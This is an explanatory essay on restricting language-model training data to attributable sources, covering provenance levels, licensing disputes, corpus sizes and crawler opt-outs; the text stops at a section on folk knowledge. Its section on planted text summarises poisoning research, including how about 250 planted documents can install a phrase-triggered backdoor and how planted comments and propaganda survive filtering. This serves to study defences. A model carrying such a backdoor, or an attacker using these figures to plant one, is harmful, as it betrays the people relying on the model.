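# What an AI trained only on attributable sources would fail to know

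## What would it mean to train an AI only on attributable sources?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from enormous amounts of text. Developers have generally taken that text from wherever they could find it, including unsigned web pages and forum posts under invented names. For legal, security or honesty reasons, some people propose that developers train models only on attributable sources, meaning sources whose origin somebody can state and check. How much text this would exclude depends on what counts as stating an origin. A web address might be enough, or the rule might require a named author and an editor who checked the work.

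### How a model acquires knowledge

A developer first assembles a corpus, the text on which the model will train. Software then splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 different tokens, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts a typical corpus at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

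In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1, and one in a thousand gives a penalty of about 10. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the same text would produce a slightly smaller penalty next time.

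The model learns facts because they help it predict text. To continue "The capital of Burkina Faso is" correctly, it needs parameters that encode the answer, which it learns from passages in the corpus that state the answer. The penalty for a poor prediction does not depend on who wrote the passage. Each token in a minister's speech counts as much as one in an unsigned comment, unless the developer deliberately changes the mix.

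After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant and shape its conduct, a stage called post-training. A rule about sources could cover that stage too, but the pretraining corpus matters most here because most of a model's factual knowledge comes from it. Barolo writes that the training data bounds what the model knows. "Knows" here means what the model can produce unaided. A model can still read a document that was absent from its corpus if a user pastes it in or a search tool fetches it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch project that accepts gaps partly for this reason. The project aims to build a model that interprets information from outside databases, not to cover everything on the web.

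### Four levels of strictness

Provenance is the record of where a text came from: its location, author, publisher and rights. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, list what a full record would contain, including the earlier sources behind a dataset, the people or machines that produced it, the dates, and the uses its creators consent to. They found no complete system for keeping such records. An admissibility rule requires some part of this record before a text may enter the corpus. The rule can be set at four levels, each including the requirements of the one before it.

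At the location level, the developer only has to be able to say where it got the text. Many corpora rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Longpre and colleagues note that its archive records each page's web address and time of capture but little more. In Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens that its makers published in full, 85.3% of the text comes from Common Crawl, according to Barolo. Outsiders usually cannot check even the location of the text used to train commercial models, because the companies keep the detailed composition of their corpora private. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, though this requirement does not keep any text out of the corpus. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the top 10% of the web domains from which the developer collected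 text, with a lighter duty for small firms.

The licence level adds permission. The developer must know the terms of use, and those terms must come from the rights holder. Permission may be a private contract or an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) defines openly licensed text as text whose copyright holder has explicitly allowed anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. It also admits public domain works, which copyright does not cover. The difficulty is knowing whether a licence is genuine. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which somebody reposts a work under a licence they had no right to grant. A licence notice can also mislead without bad faith. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a notice in a page's footer that applies only to the site's icons.

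Two careful teams can therefore apply the licence level and still build different corpora. Kandpal and colleagues include Wikipedia because they accept share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. Van Oort and colleagues exclude it because a court might treat a language model as an adaptation of its training text, and the whole model would then have to carry the same licence. Yet they use translated transcripts from YouTube-Commons, a collection that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because they were not confident that its licences came from the copyright holders.

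At the author level, the text must also name a person or organisation whose identity somebody can check. A pseudonym fails, and so does a name that nobody can verify, though a name at least gives a checker somewhere to begin. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* quotes the point that tests of authenticity can check specific claims, such as whether a given person wrote a document, but cannot determine who wrote it. An unsigned page therefore can't be tested in this way, because it has no named author to check.

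The vetting level also requires that an accountable institution checked the text before releasing it. Courts, scientific journals and newspapers with editors are the obvious candidates. An institution is accountable if readers can identify it and it can face consequences for errors, such as a correction, a lawsuit or a loss of reputation.

Stricter levels need more detailed records, which are expensive. Longpre and colleagues found that the most accurate records of training data depend on expert human labour and so cover relatively few datasets. A copied article can fail the author level simply because the website that copied it dropped the byline.

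### Five texts, four levels

The table applies the levels to five kinds of text. "Out" marks the first level that excludes a text, and all stricter levels exclude it too.

| Text | Location known | Licence from rights holder | Author named | Vetted by an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court judgment | In | In: public domain | In: the judge signs it | In: the court issues it |
| Signed newspaper article quoting an unnamed official | In | Out, unless the newspaper grants or sells a licence | If licensed, in: the reporter signs it | If licensed, in: editors check it |
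| Pseudonymous forum answer under an open licence | In | In | Out: nobody can check the name | – |
| Leaked company memo | In: the site that posted it | Out: the company never agreed | – | – |
| Proverb on an unsigned web page | In | Out: no licence, and nobody to ask | – | – |

Court judgments qualify under every version of the rule, but with some complications. Some name no individual judge, so a rule would have to accept the court as author. Kandpal and colleagues also warn that public-domain documents may quote material whose legal status is unclear.

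A developer can pay to license the newspaper article, but it is harder to decide whether the official's remarks may be included with it. The article is an attributed report in which a named source recounts what an unnamed source said. The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, requires that the unnamed source be in a position to have direct knowledge, and that a manager know who the source is and vet the material (AP, 2024). AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that the agency routinely requires more than one independent source. It also bans quotation from social media posts when nobody knows the poster's real identity. AP may therefore quote an official whom its readers cannot identify, because its own staff can. A developer who required a name for every statement inside an article would have to exclude the official's remarks as well as the poster's.

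The forum answer shows that an open licence may tell us little about a writer. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, publishes its users' answers under a share-alike licence that requires anyone who copies them to credit the author, but a pseudonym is enough. Kandpal and colleagues include these answers. On van Oort and colleagues' reading of share-alike terms, the answer would already fail at the licence level.

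A leaked memo can get further than the table suggests if a US federal employee wrote it as part of their job, because such work is in the public domain. It would then probably stop at the author level, because the name at the top still needs to be verified and the agency may refuse to confirm it.

The proverb is almost certainly too old for copyright, but the page it appears on has no licence. If a folklorist prints the same proverb in a signed, openly licensed collection, the proverb passes the author level.

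### Authorship, permission and reliability

The word "attributable" tends to run together three separate matters: who wrote a text, who may use it, and whether anyone should believe it.

*Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case whose text WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces, shows most clearly that the people who write a text may not own the rights to it. The dispute was over explanatory notes in Georgia's official code of laws. Researchers at a private company did most of the drafting, but copyright law treated the state commission that hired the company as the author. The Court held that nobody owned the notes, because the commission acted as an arm of the legislature, and neither legislators nor judges can be "authors", for copyright purposes, of what they write in their official duties. A developer could therefore credit the researchers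 who drafted the notes, but could not meet a rule that required permission from an owner.

People understandably treat an author's name as a reason to believe a text. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, observe that in journalism and science, authorship includes responsibility for the work. Someone who signs an article has something to lose if it is wrong, so the signature is useful evidence of reliability. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, similarly defines provenance as information that people can use to assess quality and trustworthiness. But this evidence does not guarantee reliability. The Society of American Archivists states that authenticity alone does not make a record's content reliable, since a genuine, signed letter can still be full of lies.

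The Society of American Archivists' older glossary defines a reliable record as one that can stand for the facts it reports, and archivists judge this partly by how close the observer was to the events. By that standard, an unnamed official who attended a meeting may be a better source than a named columnist who did not. But only the reporter and the editor, not the reader, can confirm that the official was there.

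Permission to use a source indicates even less about whether it is accurate. Old medical textbooks, including those from before antibiotics, are free to use because their copyright has expired. A current textbook may be far more accurate but unavailable without a contract.

### Unwritten and unattributed knowledge

A strict rule excludes unattributed text, which has no identifiable author or accountable publisher. If a baker explains how dough should feel in a forum post under a nickname, an ordinary model can learn from the post, but a developer who requires attribution at the author level would have to discard it. Much of what people know is never written down, as when a baker judges dough by touch and never describes how it should feel. No model trained only on text gets that knowledge directly, so the rule doesn't cause its absence.

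Some unwritten knowledge can still become available to such a model. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed more than 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos, over 470,000 hours in total, to produce text for training. Recording and crediting the baker would have a similar effect. Models can also combine written facts to reach some conclusions that nobody has written down.

Knowledge can remain in the corpus after a text containing it is removed. For example, a signed newspaper report may repeat the contents of a leaked memo that was excluded. The facts most at risk are those stated in only a few documents, because all of those documents may be unattributable.

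### How far existing experiments reach

No developer has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) at the author or vetting level. Researchers have mostly worked with the first two levels, selecting text by website or by licence, because those labels are the easiest to get. Some train a model on a restricted corpus from the start. Others run an ablation, which here means removing a class of training text and measuring what changes. They often measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions used to compare models.

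These experiments give only indirect evidence about the stricter levels. They may understate what a model would lose at the author level, because the training data for Kandpal and colleagues' two models included pseudonymous Stack Exchange answers and years of public chat logs about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. But an openly licensed corpus also lacks most modern journalism, which a developer with enough money could license and which might pass even the vetting level, so the experiments may overstate the loss in that area. One corpus, KL3M, comes closer to institutional text almost by accident, because its makers reject share-alike licences, which Kandpal and colleagues note leaves them with almost nothing except government documents.

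## Why would anyone want such a rule, and does it deliver?

A developer that adopts a rule about sources gives up text its competitors keep, so it needs good reasons. One is that developers cannot reliably remove text from a trained model. Longpre and colleagues note that methods for making a model "unlearn" some of its data often leave part of it behind or damage the model in other ways. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive, so it is much cheaper to find stolen, planted or false text before training.

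### Rights and consent

Longpre and colleagues say that artists and writers want compensation, control and credit. A developer that doesn't know whose text it has can't pay the owner, ask permission or credit anyone.

American courts have not settled whether developers need permission. The dispute is over fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The outcome depended on where the company got its copies, which is what a provenance record contains. Thirteen authors lost a similar case against Meta. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, they have asked the judge for permission to appeal,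 citing conflicting rulings.

Provenance matters even more for datasets written specially for post-training. In *Discit ergo est*, Mahari and Longpre argue that copying these datasets without permission is less likely to be fair use, because their makers created them to train AI and could sell them for that purpose. A court judging a particular case would need to know who made the dataset, whether it contains other people's work, and whether another language model wrote part of it.

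Legislators have so far asked developers mainly for disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's summary names broad groups such as public material and data from partners, so a novelist could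 not tell from it whether the company had used a particular novel.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the California law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". California's attorney general replied that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18. It had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the duty remains in force.

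Both laws may help rights holders discover what companies have done, but neither makes a developer ask their permission.

### Planted text

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into a future corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text an attacker would need. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Here the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

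The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make the largest models very hard to attack. These results suggest that extra clean text gives little protection.

It is less clear how much of this would survive in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text could weaken a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted claims favouring one company over a rival. In their two largest models, which were still small by current standards, less than 15% of the effect remained after post-training. But *Agentic Backdoors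 via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks, warns developers not to assume that post-training will remove the effects of whatever entered the corpus.

An admissibility rule has an advantage over an ordinary filter against data poisoning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that a filter must catch nearly every planted document, because a few are enough to create a backdoor. A rule that excludes text by default doesn't depend on detecting an attack, because the attacker's documents must meet its conditions to get in.

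At the first two levels those conditions are easy to meet, since anyone can register a website and put an open licence on its contents. A reputable address does not help much, because many sites let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. They simulated planting comments there and found that some would survive the steps developers use to extract and filter text. A developer might record a newspaper's address correctly and still train on something the newspaper never wrote. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to each part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately.

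Checking authors' identities would make an attack harder, though one person using their real name could still write 250 documents. The greater benefit might be that a developer who finds one planted document could look up everything else by the same author and leave it out of the next model. An editor would probably catch gibberish before publication but might miss a plausible false claim.

### Mass propaganda

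Propagandists can also try to influence models by publishing in bulk. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

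*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question to obtain 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those warned that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

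Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The explanation is plausible, but 13 questions is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out other explanations. Data voids are also compatible with deliberate manipulation, since a propagandist may choose topics because nobody else has written about them. Excluding Pravda sites would remove bad answers to such questions, but good answers would still be missing.

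Neither audit separates what the chatbots learned in training from what they found by searching the web, and a rule about the corpus would not affect the search results. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training data directly. It found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab also gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an older Meta model without post-training, to see whether it would continue them. The model was too old to have seen most of the Pravda articles, but it reproduced a false story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories almost word for word.

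That story came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster that publishes under its own name. A rule requiring an identifiable publisher could therefore exclude websites that hide their owners and still admit state media such as RT. TildeOpen's developers dealt with the problem more directly by removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, which meant judging particular publishers rather than requiring every publisher to identify itself.

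Lists of bad publishers miss a lot too. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators read 2,183 search results in nine languages and decided whether each supported a particular Kremlin narrative. They found 388 pages that did, and a blocklist of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of them. Of the pages it missed, 69% were on sites run by mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were harming Europe instead.

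About 20% of the pages from news and government sites supported a Kremlin narrative, compared with 25% of those from blogs. The researchers had searched for Kremlin themes, so these shares do not describe the web as a whole. Still, the gap between institutions and bloggers is surprisingly small. Some of the supporting pages make legitimate arguments. An editor may have good reason to publish an article against sanctions even if the Kremlin would agree with it.

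Wikipedia did much better, at about 3%, though DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found contributors citing Pravda sites there. Many of the people who write and correct Wikipedia use pseudonyms, so a strict author rule would remove one of the sources least affected by propaganda in this test.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Supporters also hope that a corpus with known sources would let users check where a model's answers came from. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does part of this for the institute's OLMo models. It searches their training data for long passages that appear word for word in the model's answer, then shows the user the documents that contain them.

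A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model relied on that document, since the same words may appear in many others, or that the passage is true. If the model rewords a fact, the tool may find no match. Other methods try to estimate how much each document influenced an answer, but Wührl and colleagues call the general problem "still largely unsolved". They add that any solution depends on knowing what is in the training data.

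Without access to the corpus, outsiders have to rely on tests like DFRLab's, which can show that a model memorised a text but not that the text was absent from training. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta might have filtered out those pages, or Llama might have been trained on them without memorising them.

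OLMoTrace works because the institute makes its training data available, including large amounts of ordinary web text. Tracing did not require excluding anonymous documents. Naming the author would make the result more useful, since the user could look into that person, but a developer could do that by labelling sources instead of excluding some of them.

### A reputation to lose

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* shows the harm that an anonymous text can do. First published in a Russian newspaper in 1903, it purports to record a secret meeting of Jewish leaders who planned to rule the world. No such meeting took place. Because the forger never came forward, readers could not question him or examine his record. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that he had copied much of the text from a French political satire of 1864, but the forgery kept spreading, and the Nazis later used it as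 propaganda.

A rule requiring a named author would exclude the bare text of the *Protocols*, and a model could still learn about the forgery from historians who sign their work. But some people promoted the *Protocols* under their own names. Sergei Nilus, a Russian religious writer, included it in a book in 1905. Henry Ford's newspaper promoted it to American readers from 1920, and Ford apologised only in 1927, after a libel suit. Ford's name made it possible to hold him responsible, but it may also have made the forgery more persuasive.

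Expert review doesn't remove the problem. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper had named authors, peer reviewers and a respected publisher, so with a licence it would have met even the vetting level. Ten of its authors withdrew that suggestion in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

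A developer who assembled a corpus in 2003 would have had no retraction to find. Accountability eventually produced a correction, which a developer can now look up by the paper's title and authors. But a developer benefits from it only by continuing to check sources after adding them to the corpus.

### The level each reason requires

Tracing requires only the location level, as long as the developer keeps the corpus and lets others search it. Payment and control require the licence level, because the rights holder has to agree. Wührl and colleagues note that blanket licences may cover some payments without identifying each contributor, whereas writers who want to build a reputation need credit. Credit does not always require the author level, since people on sites such as Stack Exchange earn reputations under pseudonyms.

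Holding a writer legally or professionally responsible requires the author level, because a penalty has to reach a real person or organisation. Defence against planted text also starts at that level, and the vetting level would add protection if editors had checked every passage that entered the corpus. None of the four levels is enough to keep out propaganda, because a developer would have to judge what a text says as well as who published it.

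## How much text would survive the rule?

Nearly all web text would survive a rule at the location level, because a developer who downloads a page knows its address. A rule at the licence level would remove far more. Copyright covers most writing automatically, so a page with no licence notice fails, and most pages have none. Researchers have counted what remains while trying to build corpora from openly licensed and public domain text. Each count includes only what one small team found and checked, so the total supply must be larger, even without text licensed through private contracts.

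### Collecting the Common Pile

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, mostly in late 2024, from 30 sources. Many hold a lot of text under a single known policy. US patents and federal documents, for instance, are in the public domain. PubMed Central, an archive of medical research, records a licence for each paper.

The team searched the rest of the web using 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, and kept any page that contained one of three Creative Commons markers, which are standard notices permitting free reuse. Many matches were false. For example, the licence might cover a photograph on the page but not the text. The team therefore manually checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered everything written on the site.

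After the team removed duplicates, poor-quality pages and text in other languages, 6.9 million English web pages (58 gigabytes) remained. That is about 3% of the filtered corpus, whereas Common Crawl supplies 85% of Dolma. The search certainly missed some licensed pages. Many sites display their licence as an image badge, which automatic tools often don't recognise, and the team dropped every domain below the top 1,000 without checking it.

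The Common Pile's advertised size of 8 terabytes overstates how much text it offers for training. Nearly two thirds of the raw collection is computer code, most of which the team filtered out. The filtered corpus is 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, the rate in the team's figures.

### Licences from people who had no right to grant them

License laundering makes all of these counts uncertain. Kandpal and colleagues call it "rampant" on YouTube, where anyone who uploads a video can mark it as openly licensed. They picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish their own material instead of using YouTube Commons, which has transcripts of about two million videos.

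They rejected two other large sources for similar reasons. OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, is known for inaccurate licence information. The data-sharing site Kaggle offered a dataset of conversations from the technology forum Hacker News, but the conversations themselves have no open licence. The team also downloaded about 330,000 small wikis and had to remove those that appeared to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics.

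Some wrong labels are honest mistakes. A licence on a whole dataset may cover only the work of compiling it and leave the copyright in each document with its author. People also invent their own terms. Kandpal and colleagues give the examples "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" and "All rights reserved / CC-BY", the second of which contradicts itself. They found no automatic method they could trust to sort this out.

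The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, audited the licence labels on popular dataset-hosting sites. It found omission rates of more than 70% and error rates of more than 50%. The datasets were mainly for post-training, so the rates may not hold for ordinary web pages, but they suggest that a developer who trusts the labels will often be wrong.

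Other teams have been less cautious. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens that includes YouTube Commons and relies heavily on OpenAlex for its scientific papers. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) reports that even a quick look at Common Corpus turns up a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text, but doesn't estimate how much.

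Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) come closer to an estimate in *The German Commons*. They applied stricter criteria to the German part of Common Corpus, which cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Some of that text was removed for poor quality, so the drop doesn't measure bad licences alone. Their own corpus also has a weakness here, because they trust the labels that libraries and other established providers supply without auditing them, and about 9% of their tokens come from YouTube Commons.

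### How the totals compare with a modern corpus

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The table compares the openly licensed corpora with that figure.

| Corpus | Tokens | Share of Qwen3's total | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | 5.6% | Old books and newspapers, 44% |
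| KL3M | 1.35 trillion | 3.8% | Company filings, 72% |
| Common Pile, after filtering | About 460 billion | 1.3% | Patents, 36% by file size |
| German Commons | 155 billion | 0.4% | Newspapers, 47% |

Adding the rows together would count a lot of text twice, because the corpora share sources such as US court decisions. The teams also used different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and Bommarito and colleagues extrapolated KL3M's total from a sample of about 60% of the documents. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap.

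Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens include trillions from textbooks, practice questions and other text that earlier Qwen models generated, so the amount of human writing is smaller. Kandpal and colleagues exclude such text because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

The amount of text used to train Qwen3 was not exceptional for its time. Langlais and colleagues report that the latest publicly documented models in 2025 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Companies with the strongest models today generally don't publish a figure, so it is hard to say whether the gap has grown.

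A developer can train for longer on a small corpus by repeating it. Kandpal and colleagues used many of their sources six times to train a model on 1 trillion tokens. Repetition trains the model more on the same facts but can't supply facts the corpus lacks.

The amount of openly licensed text is also growing. By raw size, about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, although much of that may be code.

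### What the surviving text is about

Patents make up 36% of the filtered Common Pile, research papers 19%, code 14%, old books about 7% and court decisions 4%. Openly licensed research leans heavily towards medicine. In the largest collection of papers, about 2.4 million are in medicine and only 28,000 in philosophy.

KL3M is narrower still, because most of its tokens come from reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bommarito and colleagues exclude Wikipedia partly because of its share-alike terms. Its licence also requires credit, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, told them that a general notice to customers would not be enough. For legal definitions they use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, because recent editions are under copyright.

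Government publications cover more of ordinary life than one might expect. KL3M contains a 1951 handbook for loggers in the north-eastern United States and advice on safely cooking a turducken (a chicken inside a duck inside a turkey). But these are official documents, and they contain no first-hand accounts of what went wrong when someone first tried the work.

Kandpal and colleagues say that the Common Pile has poor coverage of personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport. Its main dedicated source on cooking is Foodista, a community recipe site that contributes about 66,000 pages, compared with 17 million patent documents. Everyday advice also appears elsewhere, including in Stack Exchange and the YouTube transcripts, but the transcripts make up only 1% of the filtered text.

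Modern journalism is scarcer still. The Common Pile's news comes from 20 outlets and takes up 0.3 gigabytes, less than 0.02% of the corpus. An outlet needs only an open licence to be included, so the 20 include both Global Voices, which publishes citizen journalists from many countries, and Tasnim, an Iranian agency with close ties to the Revolutionary Guards.

Common Corpus and the German Commons contain far more news, but most of it is historical. The German newspapers go back to 1671. Langlais and colleagues accept Spanish-language books only if they were published before 1884, to be sure the copyright has expired. A model could learn a great deal from these collections about how people wrote and argued in the nineteenth century, but almost nothing about the past few decades.

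Most languages would have little text left. The Common Pile is mainly English. Almost half of Common Corpus is also English, and only nine of its languages have at least 10 billion tokens each. One of the nine is Latin, with 36 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Chinese. Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, has 464 million tokens, almost exactly as many as Yiddish. Bengali and Swahili are not among the 50 largest languages in the corpus.

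The reason is partly where the teams looked. Langlais and colleagues drew on European and American libraries, which have scanned their old books and released the results in bulk. A determined search can find more text. Common Corpus has 8 billion tokens of Dutch, but van Oort and colleagues assembled 36 billion that appear in no other pretraining corpus.

### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

A more lenient rule would admit any text whose owner has not objected. Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Counts of these objections measure something different from the licence level, because this rule admits pages whose owners have said nothing.

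The best-known count, now out of date, is in *Consent in Crisis* by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024). They examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used corpora, Dolma, C4 and RefinedWeb, and used archived copies of each site to track its rules from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely barred at least one crawler belonging to a group of AI developers and web archives.

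In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens across the three corpora came from restricted sites. By April 2024, the share in C4 was at least 5%, and at least 28% among its largest and most actively maintained sites. Restrictions grew especially fast at the large news sites in the study, whose owners had restricted 3% of their text in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later.

A much higher share of C4's tokens, 45%, came from sites whose terms of service (the legal conditions for visitors) restricted crawling, though Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms. The two signals often conflict, so a developer who wanted to respect owners' wishes would have to decide which to follow.

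The robots.txt figures overstate how much text most individual developers would lose by obeying the file. Site owners barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text on C4's largest sites, but barred Meta's from only 4.1%. A corpus built from Common Crawl would lose 13.3%, because owners closed that share to Common Crawl's crawler.

Later studies count websites instead of tokens, so they can't simply extend the series. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl.

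Less popular sites rarely opt out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and they tend to supply more text, so the share of tokens lost would probably be higher than these percentages.

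Lawenda's list of sites came from Common Crawl. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get onto the list, so it misses some of the sites that object. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% of those on the list.

Many of the objections came from software defaults rather than from the owners. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from a single template belonging to Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Shoptet opts shops out by default, and a shopkeeper has to change the setting to allow training. Lawenda found archived copies showing that the opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026. Some shopkeepers may be glad of it, but others may not know it exists. As with a laundered licence, a developer can't be sure that the opt-out reflects the rights holder's decision.

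### Named authors and vetted text

No one seems to have published a count of how much training text names an author, or how much names one whose identity can be checked. The corpora above sort text by licence, and their records may not include the author's name. Common Corpus has a "creator" field, but Langlais and colleagues use it for the institution that published, collected or curated the document.

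An author rule would leave most of the Common Pile intact, according to a rough estimate from its list of sources. Its wikis, Stack Exchange answers, GitHub discussions and Ubuntu chat logs, which come largely from people known only by a username, make up about 11% of the filtered text. Code is harder to classify, since some programmers use their real names, but adding all of it would bring the share to 25%.

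The loss looks larger in the mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used to train their models. They tested each source separately on small models and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They then cut patents from 36% of the text to 4% and repeated the wikis and forums several times. Sources written largely under usernames make up 30% of the resulting mixture, or 43% if code is included. An author rule would therefore remove much of the text the team judged most useful but keep many patents.

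There is no count for the vetting level either, and one would be difficult to produce. Peer-reviewed papers and court judgments would pass, but the Common Pile's patents include published applications, which a patent office may release before deciding whether to grant them. KL3M's company filings are a harder case because the SEC does not guarantee their accuracy, though companies can face legal action for false statements in them. The filings make up 72% of KL3M and would survive only if a company may count as the institution that vets its own reports.

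Many old newspapers have closed, so nobody remains to correct their articles. The digitized text may also differ from what was printed. Scanning produces many errors, and Langlais and colleagues built a program from Meta's Llama 3 to correct them. On badly damaged pages the program can end up rewriting the text, so some of the words in a nineteenth-century article may come from a language model.

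## What folk, oral and anonymous knowledge would be lost?

Corpora that survive a strict attribution rule contain many patents, company filings and court decisions because institutions attach names and dates to those documents. Other knowledge is often written down without a named author. A remedy may have had so many users that nobody counts as its author, an outsider who writes down a story may leave out the storyteller's name, and somebody who posts a proof online may not sign it. How much a model would lose without such texts depends on whether a named source repeats their contents and whether those contents were any good.

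### Turmeric and the need for a printed source

Folk and practical knowledge usually has no name attached because many people developed it over generations and had no reason to record who tried what first. It can include uses of plants, materials and tools that no researcher has studied.

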